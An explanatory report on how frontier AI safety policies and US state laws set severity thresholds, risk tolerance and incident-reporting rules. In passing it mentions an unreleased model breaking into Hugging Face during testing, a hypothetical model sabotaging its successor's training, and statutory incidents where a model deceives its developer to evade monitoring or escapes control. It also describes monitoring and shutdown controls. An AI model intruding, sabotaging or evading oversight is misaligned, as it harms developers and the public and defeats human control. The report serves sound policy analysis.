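# Severity thresholds and risk tolerance in frontier AI policies

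## Severity thresholds, risk tolerance and what they are for

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits the gravest risks of its most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have one. Because these policies deal only with the gravest risks, developers need a way to distinguish grave harms from ordinary ones. Some use a severity threshold, which is the amount of harm, in deaths, injuries or money, at which a policy or law treats a harm as severe or catastrophic. A California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026 also uses one.

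OpenAI has two thresholds for what it calls "severe harm". In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, the term means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, the threshold is more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the first threshold is at least 40 times higher in casualties and 200 times higher in money. OpenAI notes in the later document that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Whether it makes sense to keep both thresholds depends on what each is for, and explaining that requires a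 few terms from safety engineering.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is over some period, often a year. Risk combines the two, though standards bodies do not all define it the same way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, written for organisations of every kind, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. The paper gives priority to Guide 51 for frontier AI because the main aim there is to protect life.

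In an example with invented figures, ten people a year try to start an outbreak with a pathogen that would kill 5,000 people. A model that helps them make the pathogen raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000. The severity stays at 5,000 deaths, but the likelihood of an outbreak rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to 5 in 10,000. The increase of 4 in 10,000 a year is the model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. If the developer's safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, remove nine-tenths of that increase, the 4 in 100,000 a year left over is the model's residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards.

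One could also compare risks by multiplying severity by likelihood to get an average harm. In this example, outbreaks killed an average of half a person a year before the model existed, the same as a hazard that kills one person every two years. Few people would want a government or a company to treat the two alike. A severity threshold avoids this by marking off rare, enormous harms for separate treatment.

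### Thresholds for harm, risk, capability and compute

A severity threshold does not include a probability. An outbreak that killed 5,000 people would be above both of OpenAI's figures, however unlikely it was. An outbreak that killed 300 people would be above the legal figure but below the one in the Preparedness Framework.

Risk tolerance is the probability of a harm of a given size, over a given period, that a decision-maker is willing to accept. Suppose the developer accepts a one in 100,000 chance per year that its model leads to an outbreak with 1,000 or more deaths. Written down as a limit, this tolerance becomes a risk threshold, which combines a severity, a probability and a period. The residual risk of the model in the example is four times this limit, so the safeguards would have to remove 97.5 per cent of the increase in risk instead of 90. Researchers have proposed such numerical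 limits for frontier AI, but to apply one a developer has to know how many people will attempt an attack, how often they will succeed and how many people will die, and nobody has good figures for any of these.

Developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do to trigger safeguards and serve as a proxy for risk. OpenAI has two for biology. A model reaches "High" if it gives a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 allowed. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rank as most dangerous, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. Neither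 threshold includes a death toll or a probability. A developer could test whether a model makes novices five times more likely to succeed in creating a pathogen without learning whether ten people a year are trying or ten thousand.

Compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, are an even less direct measure of harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports that experts disagreed about how useful they are. Some liked that compute is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify it, while others worried that developers can game such a threshold and that it can quickly become ineffective. They widely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a system poses unacceptable risk. In the pathogen case, for example, a compute threshold would catch a very large model that knows little biology but could miss a smaller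 one trained specially on the subject. Legal compute thresholds help determine which models fall under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, while the company's Preparedness Framework does not depend on them.

### The four jobs of a harm figure

A harm figure can be used to set the scope of a policy, trigger safeguards, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, or determine which incidents a company must report. A figure that suits one of these purposes can be quite wrong for another.

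A policy's scope determines which risks the developer examines. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when the associated risk meets five criteria: there is a plausible causal path to the harm, evaluations can measure the capability, the harm would be severe, existing tools (such as those of 2021) could not cause it, and its effects would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The figure of thousands of people is part of only the severity criterion. Nuclear weapons could kill thousands, but OpenAI places nuclear and radiological capabilities in its Research Categories, which it studies but tracks less closely, because they do not meet all five criteria. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms.

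A lawmaker deciding what a law should cover has reason to set a lower threshold. Fortune (2026) reported that California's SB 53 requires major AI companies to publish and follow their own frameworks, and to explain in them how they will prevent catastrophic risks, which the magazine summarised as incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. With a low threshold, companies have to account for more risks in public, but the immediate requirement is to explain how they will prevent those risks, not to halt a product. OpenAI's compliance document also covers some risks with no minimum number of victims. Under loss of control, it includes autonomous conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

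A developer must trigger safeguards based on something it can observe before anyone is hurt, which rules out a death toll. OpenAI therefore ties safeguards to capability thresholds. A model at High needs them before release, and a model at Critical needs them during development as well. OpenAI first placed a model at Critical in September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such decisions depend only distantly on the harm figure. The upper two biological tiers in OpenAI's compliance document repeat the High and Critical thresholds of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word, even though the compliance document's severity bar is 40 times lower. There may be a good reason for this, since a novice who can make a known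 pathogen could kill 60 people or 6,000. Still, a reader who wants to know when OpenAI will act learns more from the tiers than from the death toll.

Whether the remaining risk is acceptable also depends on probability. A model with a one in ten chance of enabling 5,000 deaths next year and a model with a one in a billion chance both "could" cause severe harm, and a severity threshold does not distinguish between them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI undertake to base go/no-go release decisions on whether systemic risks (the EU AI Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models) are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). OpenAI writes that it considers the scale and probability of harm and adds safety margins, but its description of that judgment gives no number for "acceptable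 levels". The 50-death figure could not serve as that number, because a rule against any chance at all of 50 deaths would exclude nearly every capable model, while a rule permitting any smaller harm would allow a model that was almost certain to cause 49 deaths.

Incident reporting concerns events that have already happened, so their likelihood no longer matters, and the severity threshold has to be low enough to catch warnings. Suppose a user of the pathogen model infects himself and two housemates, and all three die. That is far below either of OpenAI's figures, but a regulator could learn more about the danger from it than from almost any other event. If reports were required only at thousands of deaths, the first would come after the catastrophe. OpenAI's incident response plan uses separate definitions "optimized for operational decision-making", and the company then checks each incident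 against the reporting rules in the laws that apply.

The two figures are therefore compatible, with one guiding OpenAI's own priorities and the other defining its obligations to regulators. When OpenAI announced the compliance document, it described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. That may well be true of safeguards, but the legal threshold for harm is lower, at 50 deaths, while OpenAI's own starts in the thousands.

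### How the frameworks began

The practice dates from 2023, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed what it called responsible scaling policies. OpenAI credits that proposal as an influence. Anthropic published a policy under that name in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December with the first Preparedness Framework, a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning how the company would respond. Its models were then well short of the levels in question. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* already had the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it was vaguer about people, covering the severe harm or death of "many individuals". Version 2, published in April 2025, changed this to "thousands". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company would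 revise the framework, but version 2 was still the current text at the start of December.

Most of the methods in frontier AI policies come from older risk management. In METR's (2025) example framework for a hypothetical developer, risk assessment moves from identifying risks to analysing them and then to deciding whether to accept them. Ziosi and colleagues add an earlier planning stage, in which an organisation sets the criteria for acceptable risk that it will later use to evaluate the results. Setting the criteria first matters because a developer that chooses its tolerance after seeing the test results can always choose one that the model passes.

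### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 organisations promised to set such limits in advance by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

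In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, archived by AGORA), the companies committed to define thresholds at which a severe risk from one of their models, if safeguards did not reduce it enough, would be "deemed intolerable". They agreed to consult trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, to explain how they chose the thresholds, and to give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. They would develop and deploy a model further only if they judged that the residual risks would stay below the thresholds. If no safeguard could keep the risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

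On paper, this is a promise about which risks a company will accept, and that requires a probability. "Severe" describes the size of the harm, and "intolerable" means that the risk of it is too high. But the commitments are voluntary, and each company may define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. A company can therefore satisfy the wording with capability thresholds alone and never state what chance of a severe harm it would tolerate. For the pathogen model, it could set the threshold at "a novice can make a known threat with its help."

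Companies have been less consistent in keeping their promise to explain the thresholds. They were to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in early 2025. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for Z.ai, which signed the commitments as Zhipu.ai. The institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) notes that OpenAI had not stated how it defined its thresholds. OpenAI gives its reason for setting a high bar for severe harm, but does not explain why the bar is thousands of deaths rather than hundreds.

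At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government. This included deciding when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards, such as by helping someone make biological or chemical weapons. Meanwhile, the companies' own documents, which were voluntary promises in early 2024, have acquired legal weight. Fortune reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

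## The figures developers have published

Anthropic published a numerical threshold for catastrophe before OpenAI did but has since removed it. OpenAI replaced a vague description of the number of people harmed with a figure in the thousands. Of six other large developers, only xAI gave figures, in its 2025 policy. The rest used words or a rating scale.

### Anthropic's figure of 2023

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" and gave the example of "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage" (Anthropic, 2023). The definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the worst catastrophes could be far worse than this, and that it was leaving aside broader social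 processes in which AI plays an indirect part.

The figure was only an example, so an event with 900 deaths could also count. The number still mattered, because Anthropic used "catastrophe" and "catastrophic harm" throughout the policy for events of this magnitude. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. An ASL-1 model, such as a program that only plays chess, obviously posed no risk of catastrophe. An ASL-2 model showed early signs of dangerous abilities. For example, it might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not find, but too unreliably to be useful. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a world without language models, or would show early signs of being able to operate and copy itself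 on its own.

Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. It promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until thorough adversarial testing had found no risk of catastrophe. The company used "catastrophe" to mean roughly an event on the scale of thousands of deaths.

### How the figure disappeared

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, no longer included the figure. Anthropic repeated its commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but did not define "catastrophic" in the text or the glossary.

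Anthropic explained why it changed or removed several other numbers. It extended the interval between evaluations from the three months required in version 1.0 to six because teams were rushing tests to meet the deadline. It also dropped a rule about spending 1 per cent of compute on drawing out a model's full abilities, and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the danger level. It said that such specifics go out of date and that the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise buffer. The changelog does not mention the death and dollar figures.

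The new structure of the policy may be the reason, though Anthropic does not say so. In 2023 a safety level described a class of models, and that description relied on the word "catastrophe". From version 2.0 a safety level is a set of safeguards, and a capability threshold determines when the company must apply them. The threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. To judge this, Anthropic compared what attackers could do with full access to the model to what they could do with the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

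That comparison does not require a death toll, but someone has to decide which weapons are severe enough to count. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It worked from a list of particular capabilities, which it treated as sensitive and planned to share with government AI safety institutes and an industry body. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the list included a weapon that could kill 200 people.

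Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy still gave precise numbers for capabilities, but it didn't specify how many people would have to be at risk to cause concern. A model would cross the threshold for speeding up AI research if the effective computing power behind the world's best model grew as much in one year as it had, on average, in two years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 times 35, or roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year.

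The next two revisions left this unchanged. Version 2.1, effective 31 March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, narrowed the range of insiders that one security standard had to guard against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in its 2.2 text, defines the state-programme threshold as the ability to raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. That suggests a very large potential harm, but the threshold measures the attackers' skill and does not specify the size of the attack.

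### Catastrophic risk in its plain meaning

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, restored a definition of "catastrophic risk" but not the number. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that it uses the term generally for the gravest harms that advanced AI could do, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". It uses the term in its "plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. Anthropic addresses the specific thresholds in laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

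The figure had already been missing for 16 months when Anthropic released version 3.0. The company rewrote the policy mainly because of a collective action problem. The overall risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so it no longer wanted to promise safeguards that its rivals might not match. That reason has no bearing on how large a catastrophe is. Anthropic said it avoided the statutory definitions to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most, without expanding it to cover every legal obligation.

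The examples in the footnote are far more severe than those of 2023. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have been a catastrophe under version 1.0. It would not threaten humanity's existence, and it probably would not destabilise global systems, although the September 11 attacks, which killed about 3,000 people, show that political consequences can be out of proportion to the death toll. The words "such as" and "generally" still let Anthropic count such an attack as catastrophic, so the definition has no clear minimum severity.

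Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic seems to use "catastrophic" for smaller events too. One threshold covers models that help people with basic technical backgrounds to produce known chemical or biological weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". A group of science graduates with a known chemical agent could kill a great many people but seems unlikely to destabilise the world. Either the threshold covers only the worst of these weapons, or "catastrophic" refers to less severe harm there than in the footnote.

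The remaining thresholds describe severity in ways that would be hard to express in deaths or dollars. One covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Another covers automating research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. These events might not kill anyone when they happen. If a model quietly tampered with the training of its successor, for example, a threshold based on deaths would not be met until much later, if at all.

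### The comparison with COVID-19

Version 3.0 included one benchmark that a reader can look up, the damage from COVID-19. Its threshold covered models that significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to create and use novel chemical or biological weapons with potential damages "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". By version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, the threshold was lower. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified weapons that could cause events with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19".

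According to its changelog, Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern" and did not elaborate.

Version 3.0 set its threshold above the death toll of COVID-19. Countries reported about 7 million deaths from the disease to the World Health Organization, which estimated that the true toll for 2020 and 2021 alone was about 15 million. The later wording refers to "thousands" of deaths, which implies a minimum of 2,000, and even the reported COVID-19 count is 3,500 times that. A weapon capable of killing 7 million people would therefore have fallen short of the version 3.0 threshold but meets the later one.

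The same revision also made the capability test stricter, so the threshold did not simply become easier to cross. A model must now "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that currently limits the development of such weapons, where previously it had only to "significantly help". With the model's help, a well-resourced team must be able to design and deploy the weapon. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With only the best AI models of 2023, that team would have needed to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model that speeds up a capable team without replacing the specialist might have met the old capability test but would fail the new one.

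Both versions leave a gap between the two weapons thresholds of 2026. Suppose a team of trained biologists uses a model to design a new pathogen that could kill 50,000 people. The threshold for known weapons does not fit because the pathogen is new and the team is expert, and the threshold for novel weapons does not fit because 50,000 deaths are far fewer than COVID-19 caused. Yet the event would have been a catastrophe by the example of 2023. Anthropic's safeguards might well block the request in practice, since the company applies its ASL-3 protections to a range of biological misuse.

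### OpenAI's move to thousands

OpenAI's December 2023 beta framework gave a threshold for harm to people alongside its dollar figure, the "severe harm or death of many individuals", but did not say how many. OpenAI called any risk on that scale a "catastrophic risk", a term that included existential risk but was not limited to it.

In version 2, published in April 2025, OpenAI renamed the category "severe harm" and set its human threshold at "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". In the beta, "severe harm" meant the harm to each injured person, so the name can mislead anyone comparing the two texts. The new definition no longer mentions existential risk, although any such event would be far above the threshold. The dollar figure did not change.

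OpenAI lists its main revisions in the change log, including the new criteria for tracking a capability and the removal of the "low" and "medium" levels, which it had not used in its operations. It does not explain there why it set its figure in the thousands.

The definition affected which risks the framework covers. In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion, the use of models to manipulate people's beliefs. It explained that the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria. It now handles them through its usage rules, its guidelines for how models should behave and its investigations of misuse. Under the beta, someone could have argued that a manipulated election harmed "many individuals". That is much harder to argue when severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars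 in economic losses.

OpenAI's table of capability thresholds and their associated harms does not use the figure of thousands of deaths in any of its six rows, two each for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement. The only death toll is in the Critical row for biology, where OpenAI warns that spreading the ability to create a new threat as severe as the most dangerous known agents "could cause millions of deaths". That is about a thousand times the bar in its own definition, and close to the scale that Anthropic conveys with COVID-19. At the Critical level for self-improvement, OpenAI says AI research would move so fast that the company's existing practices could no longer identify new risks or ensure human control. The precise figures for self-improvement measure speed, as Anthropic's do. One test is whether a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time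 it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI planned to revise the framework because of two events that had little to do with the size of the severity threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company's Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that an unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. OpenAI said the framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. The most concrete change it announced was monitoring that checks every token, or fragment of text, that a model processes. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using about 20 per cent more computation.

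OpenAI kept using the existing framework while the revision was under way, and applied it on 1 September when it placed Astra at Critical. On 18 November it published safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a mechanism halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The safeguards do not redefine severe harm, and OpenAI's published threshold is still the one in version 2.

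### The other developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft risk management framework in February 2025 with much lower figures. It called for heightened safeguards when a request carried a foreseeable and non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, so the figures did not apply to every way in which a model might hurt people. Even on the lowest reading of its wording, OpenAI's bar is about 20 times higher in lives and 200 times higher in money.

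Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon described severity in words, without figures. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, the test was whether the model would add to the expected harm at a "severe" scale, which the framework did not quantify. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 started from a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of high-impact biological weapons to people with little skill, and worked backwards to the capabilities that could cause them. It specified who would do what in each outcome but set no minimum number of victims. Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, described capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, also without a death toll.

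In February 2025, Microsoft rated a model's risk in each tracked area as low, medium, high or critical. NVIDIA's 2025 risk assessment produced a numerical score from features such as a model's capabilities, intended use and degree of autonomy. Although it is a number, the score only ranks models by risk. A model that scores 4 is riskier than one that scores 2, but the score does not show whether the danger is 50 deaths or 50,000.

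All six texts date from 2025. Companies revise these policies often, and the wording in force at the end of 2026, including xAI's figures, may differ.

| Developer and text | Date | Deaths or injuries | Money | Other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | "Large-scale devastation" |
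| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | None | None | "Catastrophic", undefined |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | May 2025 | None | None | "Catastrophic", undefined |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | None | None | Plain meaning; novel weapons "far beyond" COVID-19 |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | July 2026 | None | None | Plain meaning; novel weapons comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, beta | December 2023 | "Many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Catastrophic risk" |
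| OpenAI, version 2 | April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe harm" |
| xAI, draft | February 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion | Limited to certain kinds of attack |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | None | None | "Severe" |
| Meta | February 2025 | None | None | List of catastrophic outcomes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None | None | Capability thresholds |
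| Microsoft | February 2025 | None | None | Low to critical |
| NVIDIA | 2025 | None | None | Numerical risk score |

### What a number adds and what it loses

If someone used a model to attack a power grid in winter, killing 400 people and causing $30 billion in damage, the harm would exceed both of xAI's published figures, fall below both of OpenAI's, and be smaller than Anthropic's 2023 example. Whether it would meet the threshold under Anthropic's current wording, or count as "severe" under Google DeepMind's, depends on who is judging, and two employees of the same company could read the text differently in good faith.

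A number also makes revisions visible. If OpenAI changed "thousands" to "tens of thousands", a reader comparing the two versions would notice and could ask why, whereas a company that relies on the word "severe" can raise its threshold without editing the text. A number also helps a company decide which risks to leave out, as OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows, whether or not one agrees with the decision.

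A single figure does not distinguish between the harms above it. An event that kills 5,000 people and one that kills 5 million both count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, although most people would go to much greater lengths to prevent the larger one. OpenAI has to mention "millions of deaths" separately to convey the difference. Anthropic's plain-meaning definition emphasizes the worst outcomes from the start, and it can include harms for which the number of deaths is the wrong measure, such as a sabotaged AI system or a sudden shift in military power.

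The COVID-19 comparison falls between the two. It gives an order of magnitude and covers a pandemic's closed schools, lost work and political strain as well as its deaths. It is less exact than it looks, because "consequences" could mean the 7 million reported deaths, the 15 million estimated ones or the trillions of dollars in lost output. The choice of measure would determine whether a model crosses the threshold if it helped make a weapon that might kill 8 million people, but not if the weapon might kill 100 million.

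## The figures in laws and regulatory codes

Unlike a figure in a company's own policy, which guides only that company, a figure in a statute has legal consequences, and lawmakers have attached very different consequences to similar figures. The first versions of the California and New York legislation would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a harm above the figure. The state laws that replaced them allow the release but require developers to publish their safety policies and report certain incidents. The European Union sets no harm figure, but developers who sign its code of practice promise to hold back a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

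### California's vetoed bill

California's first attempt was SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which both chambers of the legislature passed in August 2024. It mainly covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill used the term "critical harm" for the gravest outcomes. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted.

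The legislature did not define "mass casualties", so a court would have had to decide whether 30 deaths were enough. The clause on weapons did not mention financial damage, so a radiological device that killed nobody but closed a port for a year could have counted only as a harm "of comparable severity".

Under the bill, a developer could not use or release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The bill gave no probability at which a risk became unreasonable. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider, among other things, whether the developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparably powerful models.

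If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

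The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) analysed a June 2024 draft of the bill that already contained the $500 million figure. It described a ban limited to such extreme cases as "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In June 2025, a report he had ordered called for transparency in how companies develop models and for whistleblower protection, according to Johnson's *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*.

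### SB 53

SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is mostly about transparency. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, has the full definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

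- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries both count toward the threshold, so five deaths and 46 serious injuries would meet it, though summaries often mention only the deaths. An earlier draft set a higher threshold of more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The property damage threshold is twice that of SB 1047.

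SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk determines what a developer has to write about, but the law does not forbid releasing a model that poses such a risk. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models pass the 10^26 threshold, must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. It must summarise its assessments whenever it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

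Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not publishing a required document, misleading the public about its risks, not reporting an incident or departing from its own framework. That is at most 0.2 per cent of the revenue that brings a company under these rules. Releasing a model would not in itself violate SB 53 even if the company had concluded that the model had a one in ten chance of killing 60 people, as long as the company said so openly and its framework permitted the release. Victims could still sue under other laws.

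The figure also affects which warnings the law protects. A developer may not punish an employee whose job is to manage these risks for giving a warning, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. An employee worried about an accident with 30 victims would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53, or would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

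Lawmakers made it easier to update the scope of SB 53 than its harm figure. Each year from 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not that of "catastrophic risk", which contains the harm figure. The dollar amounts in SB 1047 would have risen with inflation, but those in SB 53 do not. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the $1 billion threshold will be worth about $740 million in today's money by 2036.

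### Which incidents a developer must report in California

SB 53 separately defines the "critical safety incidents" that a developer must report. Two of the four kinds require only one injured person. One is the theft, alteration or unauthorised use of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if this leads to death or bodily injury. The other is a loss of control over a model with the same result. A third kind requires no injury and occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

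The fourth kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so the figure of 50 matters again. In the earlier example, a user infects himself and two housemates with a pathogen that a model helped him make. Nobody stole the weights and the model never escaped control, so only this category could apply. On a strict reading, the risk has materialised only if there are more than 50 victims, while on a looser one, the model need only have created a risk of a large outbreak that led to some harm. Because the wording permits either reading, a developer could decide in good faith that three deaths from a homemade pathogen were not reportable. The lower bar works well for accidents and theft, but it may miss early signs of deliberate misuse.

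Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue have the same reporting duties, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in January 2027.

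### New York's lower figure and weaker law

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, began with a higher casualty figure than California's law and much stronger consequences. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A large developer could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

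Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating a rewrite. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, though legislators won some changes. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

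The amendments lowered the casualty figure from 100 to 51 but made the law much weaker by removing the ban on deployment and cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the first version, a developer could not have released a model with an unreasonable risk of killing 160 people, but the ban would not have covered a model with the same chance of killing 60. The developer must now account for both risks but may release both models.

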